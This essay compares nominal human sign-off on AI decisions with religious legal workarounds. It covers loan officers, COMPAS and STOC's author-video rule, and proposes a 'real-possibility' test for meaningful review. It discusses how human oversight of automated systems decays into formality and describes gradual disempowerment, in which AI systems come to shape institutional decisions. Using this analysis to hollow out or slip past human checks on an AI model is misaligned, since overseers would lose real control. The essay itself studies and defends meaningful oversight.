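Most rules on human sign-off regulate the reviewer's powers or working conditions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a rule that tests whether people understand what they put their names to. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems, and people can now submit a result without understanding it or knowing why anyone wanted it. The organisers feared talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

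Every submission to STOC 2027 therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference asks in its *Author Video Instructions* for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. At least one author must be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but not to generate the presentation itself. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk regardless of the paper's technical merits.

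The requirement is harder to meet than a signature requirement, because an author who has read only the abstract would struggle to talk for 20 minutes about why the proof works. He could still rehearse a script written by an AI, and nobody can interrupt with a question because he records the talk in advance. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a correct proof. The committee calls its new policies experiments and still bases its judgment mainly on the paper, not the video.

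Reviewers are not required to watch the videos, so this rule could become a formality too. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if they divided them evenly. That is manageable, but reviewers also have papers to read and may well watch only the videos for submissions that look suspicious. The benefits office could borrow the idea with much less work by asking its reviewer to explain two of each day's 300 approvals, chosen at random, to a colleague who can ask questions.

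## Where the comparison with human sign-off holds and where it fails

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between religious workarounds and human sign-off on AI decisions, so critics have not tested the one that follows. The nearest precedents are Nevins's and Barmash's opinions on machines that work for Jews on the Sabbath, but neither writer compared such work with a person approving a machine's decision.

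### What the two practices share

In both practices, much depends on whether one word applies. If the bank's deal with its customer is a "sale", the markup is lawful. If an officer's click means that a refusal was not "solely" automated, the lender can argue that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws and official documents and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, which allows the same argument. European regulators and judges now look past a token signature, much as the jurists who forbade organised tawarruq looked past its two sales.

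Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this use of a human "regulatory arbitrage", the term El-Gamal adapted for Islamic finance. They give the example of American medical software, which may need costly clearance as a medical device if it diagnoses patients by itself, but probably does not if it advises a clinician who can review the basis for its advice. The Duke University team that built Sepsis Watch, which alerts staff to a life-threatening reaction to infection, worked with regulators to make sure it counted as advice. Crootof and colleagues note that the exemption depends on whether the designer intends a clinician to review the advice, even if nobody does. Similarly, the owner who lifted his cow out of the pit on a festival needed only to state the right purpose.

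In both cases, competition pushes companies to spend less on the formal step. Suppose a loan officer costs her employer 30 an hour and a lender receives 50,000 applications a year. A careful lender that reviews each file for six minutes pays 150,000 a year, and a careless one that reviews each for 30 seconds pays 12,500. Applicants cannot tell the two apart. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand decisions to AI. Futurium's opinion piece *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* predicts that no company will voluntarily slow down to human speed, because its competitors won't. The pressure is probably stronger on sign-off than on Islamic finance, because devout customers will pay extra for a sharia-compliant loan, while few borrowers choose a lender for the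 way it reviews refusals.

The certifier may also be paid by the organisation she certifies. Islamic banks normally pay their own Sharia boards, and lenders pay their own loan officers. The loan officer is in the weaker position because a lender can advertise for a replacement, whereas a bank that loses a famous jurist may also lose customers.

Exceptions for need also tend to become routine. Usmani accepted murabaha as a temporary step, but banks relied on it for decades. A possible parallel for sign-off is the GDPR's exception for automated decisions that a contract makes necessary, which the European Commission has proposed to loosen. A proposal is much weaker evidence than decades of practice, though. The drift is also not inevitable, since Zomet still reserves its delayed circuits for people with a real need.

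### Act, control and consent

The comparison is weakest for Sabbath devices. A timer's owner controls what happens without having to act on the Sabbath, whereas an officer whose sign-off is empty still clicks but has no control, because the outcome is whatever the model recommended. The remedies are also opposite, since a rabbi who thinks timers have gone too far wants people to control less on the Sabbath, while a regulator who thinks sign-off has become empty wants the officer to control more.

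Contracts that avoid interest are a closer match for human sign-off. In the American home-finance deals, the bank acted as an owner while bearing almost none of an owner's risk. Similarly, a reviewer who spends one second on a claim signs off on it without deciding anything.

Someone who leaves an AI agent running over the Sabbath neither performs the agent's actions nor controls them. Jewish law may count both facts in his favour, but a customer harmed by the agent's decision would have good reason to hold them against him.

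Obedience may also be the purpose of a religious rule. A customer may believe that God permitted one contract and forbade another, and that choosing the permitted one is an act of worship even if both cost her 1,200. On that view, a workaround can fully comply with the rule without changing anyone's finances. Sign-off has no equivalent defence, because legislators usually require review to protect the applicant, not to test whether loan officers are obedient.

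The contrast has exceptions on both sides. Al-Qaradawi thought the ban on riba protected the poor, and anyone who agrees with him can ask whether murabaha protects them too. Crootof and colleagues report that some Europeans consider human involvement in a decision a fundamental right, whether or not people decide more accurately than machines. But even those who hold this view presumably want a person to consider the applicant, and a click does not show that anyone has.

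The people affected also differ in how much choice they have. Spiro and Fink both signed their iska, which turned out badly for Fink, but a rejected loan applicant chose neither the model nor the officer. If a heter iska is a sham, the people who made it are responsible for the religious wrong, whereas a sham review leaves an applicant without a loan. Some religious workarounds come close to this, such as a general heter iska that covers bank customers who have never read it. Usually, though, a believer can answer a critic by saying that she knew what she was signing, a defense the lender does not have for the people it refuses.

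### What a weak reviewer can still do

A reviewer who rarely catches an error may still be useful. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a human. The reviewer might correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, explain its decisions, show respect for the people affected, be answerable for the result, slow the process, or connect the system to its users. The requirement might also be meant to preserve her job, or to show that someone has done something about the risks of automation (the "stand-in" role). Crootof and colleagues take no position on whether a person should be involved, but they criticize lawmakers for rarely saying which role that person should play.

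Of the things sign-off can do, slowing the process requires the least from the loan officer. Suppose a lender installs a faulty update that makes its model refuse every applicant under 25. Without sign-off, the model could refuse 50,000 people overnight. An officer who takes 30 seconds to confirm each refusal can confirm only 960 in an eight-hour day, even if she reads none of them, which gives someone else time to notice the error. This protection disappears if she can approve refusals in batches, as the Cigna doctors did.

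Giving reasons demands more than signing off. An officer who understands why the lender refused an application can give the applicant something to contest, but one who doesn't may invent a reason afterwards, which could make a bad decision more persuasive. A 2021 study that Crootof and colleagues cite found that legal decisions seemed less legitimate the more AI was involved.

The argument from dignity has two versions. In the stronger one, any human involvement makes a decision more humane, because deciding on data alone treats the applicant as an object. In the weaker one, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the reviewer matters because of what she does, such as listening to the applicant's circumstances. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it does not justify requiring sign-off from a reviewer who never opens the file.

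Even poor human correction can help if the machine is bad enough. Michigan once used a system called MIDAS to find unemployment fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and if nobody replied, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different from the others, and a 44 percent error rate is still dreadful. But the difference is large, and when the state settled a lawsuit over the system, it agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

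A rarely used power may also matter the one time it is needed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received warnings of an imminent nuclear attack and correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Defenders of weak sign-off can argue that reviewers keep the right to reject the machine's answer even if they don't use it for years. A court or an employer can make that right effective again by giving the reviewer more time, which is easier than recreating the post after it has been abolished.

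Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) draws a less hopeful lesson from Petrov. He understood the limits of the machine and had 30 minutes to decide, while many systems now act in milliseconds. People who only supervise automated systems become bored, and in time their organisations lose the skills needed to question those systems.

### False comfort and misplaced blame

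Green argues that human oversight makes flawed systems look safe enough to use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if scores never change a sentence, courts have no reason to use them. If scores do change sentences, the court's worries about error and bias remain, and he sees little evidence that judges' discretion can resolve them.

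He adds that people often override algorithms for the worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently detained defendants despite algorithmic recommendations to release them. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, views automation more favourably. She finds it ironic that lawmakers insist most strongly on a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in fields such as health care and transport.

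Defenders of weak sign-off can reply that these objections are mostly about accuracy, and that an officer who is bad at spotting errors may still slow the process or give the applicant reasons. That is a fair reply if the lender is honest about the officer's role. But if the lender tells the public that a person checks every refusal, people will assume the officer is there to catch mistakes. A lender that only wanted to slow the model down could limit it to 960 refusals a day without requiring a signature.

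Green proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the report. This would put the main check before the first decision, when it is easiest to reject the algorithm. This check could also become a formality, as the short opinions issued by some Sharia boards suggest, but critics could at least examine a public report.

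In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 1979, for example, a relief valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had earlier ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters, yet the newspapers mainly blamed human error.

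Green gives a more recent example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a facial-recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had made mistakes, but their superiors had chosen to use the system.

Critics of murabaha say that the bank takes title but doesn't bear an owner's losses. A reviewer who cannot change the outcome is in the reverse position, taking the blame for a decision without having the power to make it.

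Someone who values accountability could answer Elish that removing the officer would not make the lender's executives any more answerable and might leave the applicant with nobody to complain to. That is a weak reason for keeping a signature that the officer has no time to think about. It better supports holding the lender liable whoever signed, so that the lender gains nothing from having an employee to blame.

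Kulveit and colleagues raise the broadest objection. They argue that governments and markets have served people fairly well largely because they depended on people to work, pay taxes and staff institutions, where officials could sometimes refuse an order. As AI takes over that work, the dependence weakens, even if people keep all their formal powers and no AI seizes control. Politicians might still vote on laws, for example, but rely on AI systems to suggest, draft and interpret them. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight as a possible remedy, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

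A power that goes unused may be hard to revive. An officer who has confirmed 50,000 refusals may no longer know how to assess an application, and the lender may have nobody left who could teach her. There is a precedent in the heter iska, under which managers kept the contractual right to swear that they had earned nothing, but rabbinical courts almost entirely stopped hearing such oaths.

Supporters of sign-off can point out that Kulveit and colleagues themselves think stopgaps may be important steps towards something better. The larger scenario is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Recent progress gives little reason to expect an interruption soon. The claim that capable machines will leave people powerless is more doubtful, since voters and legislators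 could still choose to accept slower decisions.

### A loan officer and the real-possibility test

In a blog post set in South Africa, Hlophe describes a reviewer with 847 AI credit decisions to clear before the end of the day. Over eight hours, that allows 34 seconds for each. Suppose one applicant's income fell during parental leave, she has since returned to full pay, and the model recommends refusing her. The sign-off passes the real-possibility test only if the reviewer could approve the loan and have that decision stand.

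| What to examine | Evidence that she could approve the loan | Evidence that she could not |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She can spend six minutes on this file | The software closes each file after 30 seconds |
| Information | She sees the bank statements and a letter from the employer | She sees a score and the word "refuse" |
| Authority | Her approval releases the money | A second model refuses every loan that she approves |
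| Cost of disagreeing | Approving takes no more effort than refusing | Approving requires a 15-minute form and puts her bonus at risk |
| Record of disagreement | Past approvals against the model's advice have stood | Nobody has overruled the model in 10,000 files, though an audit found 200 errors |

Without enough time, information and authority, the officer cannot make a considered decision in the applicant's favour. If disagreeing is very difficult or risky for the officer, it is still possible but can be so rare that the possibility hardly matters. The record is only evidence about these other conditions. One considered approval that stood would show that the officer was able to disagree at least once, just as the people who ran off with the tithe coins showed that the gifts were real.

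Overturning a refusal can take more of the officer's time than it seems. If she spends six minutes reading the file and another 15 on the form, she could have confirmed 42 refusals in the same time at 30 seconds each. She also takes a greater personal risk by approving the loan. If the applicant defaults, the lender has a loss that can be traced to her, whereas a wrongly confirmed refusal may never come to light because the applicant never gets the chance to repay.

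Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give a more exact account of authority. They model the reviewer as an "oracle", a term from computing theory for an outside source that a program consults. She is answering what they call a "real query" if at least two of her possible answers would leave the program with different sets of possible results. Stopping the program without any result does not count as a different result.

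If the officer's approval releases the money, O(approve) contains only "approved" and O(refuse) only "refused", so the query is real. If a second model refuses every loan she approves, both sets contain only "refused", and her answer makes no difference. If the model refuses only some of them, the query is real, because the applicant can get the loan only if the officer approves it.

The definition concerns how the program uses the officer's answer, so a query can be real even if she has one second to respond. Chiodo and colleagues recognise this and list human and organisational failures separately, including fatigue, too little time and a lack of courage. The real-possibility test requires both that the program will act on her answer and that her working conditions allow her to form one.

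### What the test misses

An officer may be able to examine any one file without being able to examine them all. Suppose a proper reading takes six minutes and a quick confirmation takes 30 seconds. With 200 files, the officer can read 69 properly in eight hours and confirm the other 131. With 847 files, she can read only ten properly. Her employer could truthfully tell each of the 847 applicants that she might have read their file properly, although at least 837 will not get such a reading. An auditor should therefore also ask how many files she could have examined properly in the same day.

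The test also doesn't measure whether the officer decides well, so someone who overruled the model at random would pass. A quota of disagreements would make this worse, because officers could meet it by overruling sound recommendations. Green argues that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

Conversely, a sign-off that fails the test may still do some good. The officer who confirms 960 refusals a day without reading them has no real part in any of the decisions, but she slows down a faulty model. The lender should not call her work a review, because it fails the test, but whether to keep her depends on what else could slow the model down and at what cost.

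A more serious gap is that the test examines one decision at a time. Moshe Feinstein raised a similar problem with Sabbath timers. He objected, as quoted in Abraham's *On the Role and Authority of a Halakhic Decisor*, that timers would let people do every kind of work on the Sabbath, even in factories, which he considered the greatest possible degradation of the day. Putting one lamp on a timer changes the Sabbath little, but running a whole economy on timers might leave nothing of it. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions in a similar way. Officials might be able to reverse any single decision while AI systems determined which cases reached them, what the files contained and which outcomes they could choose.

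Abraham distrusts the religious version of this argument. He asks who decides what the character of the Sabbath is, and suspects that rabbis who appeal to it are often defending whatever they are used to. People who want to preserve "human control" face the same challenge. They need to say which decisions humans should make and how anyone could tell if humans had stopped making them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some measures, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. Counting signatures would not reveal that fraction, since a person might have signed all of those decisions.
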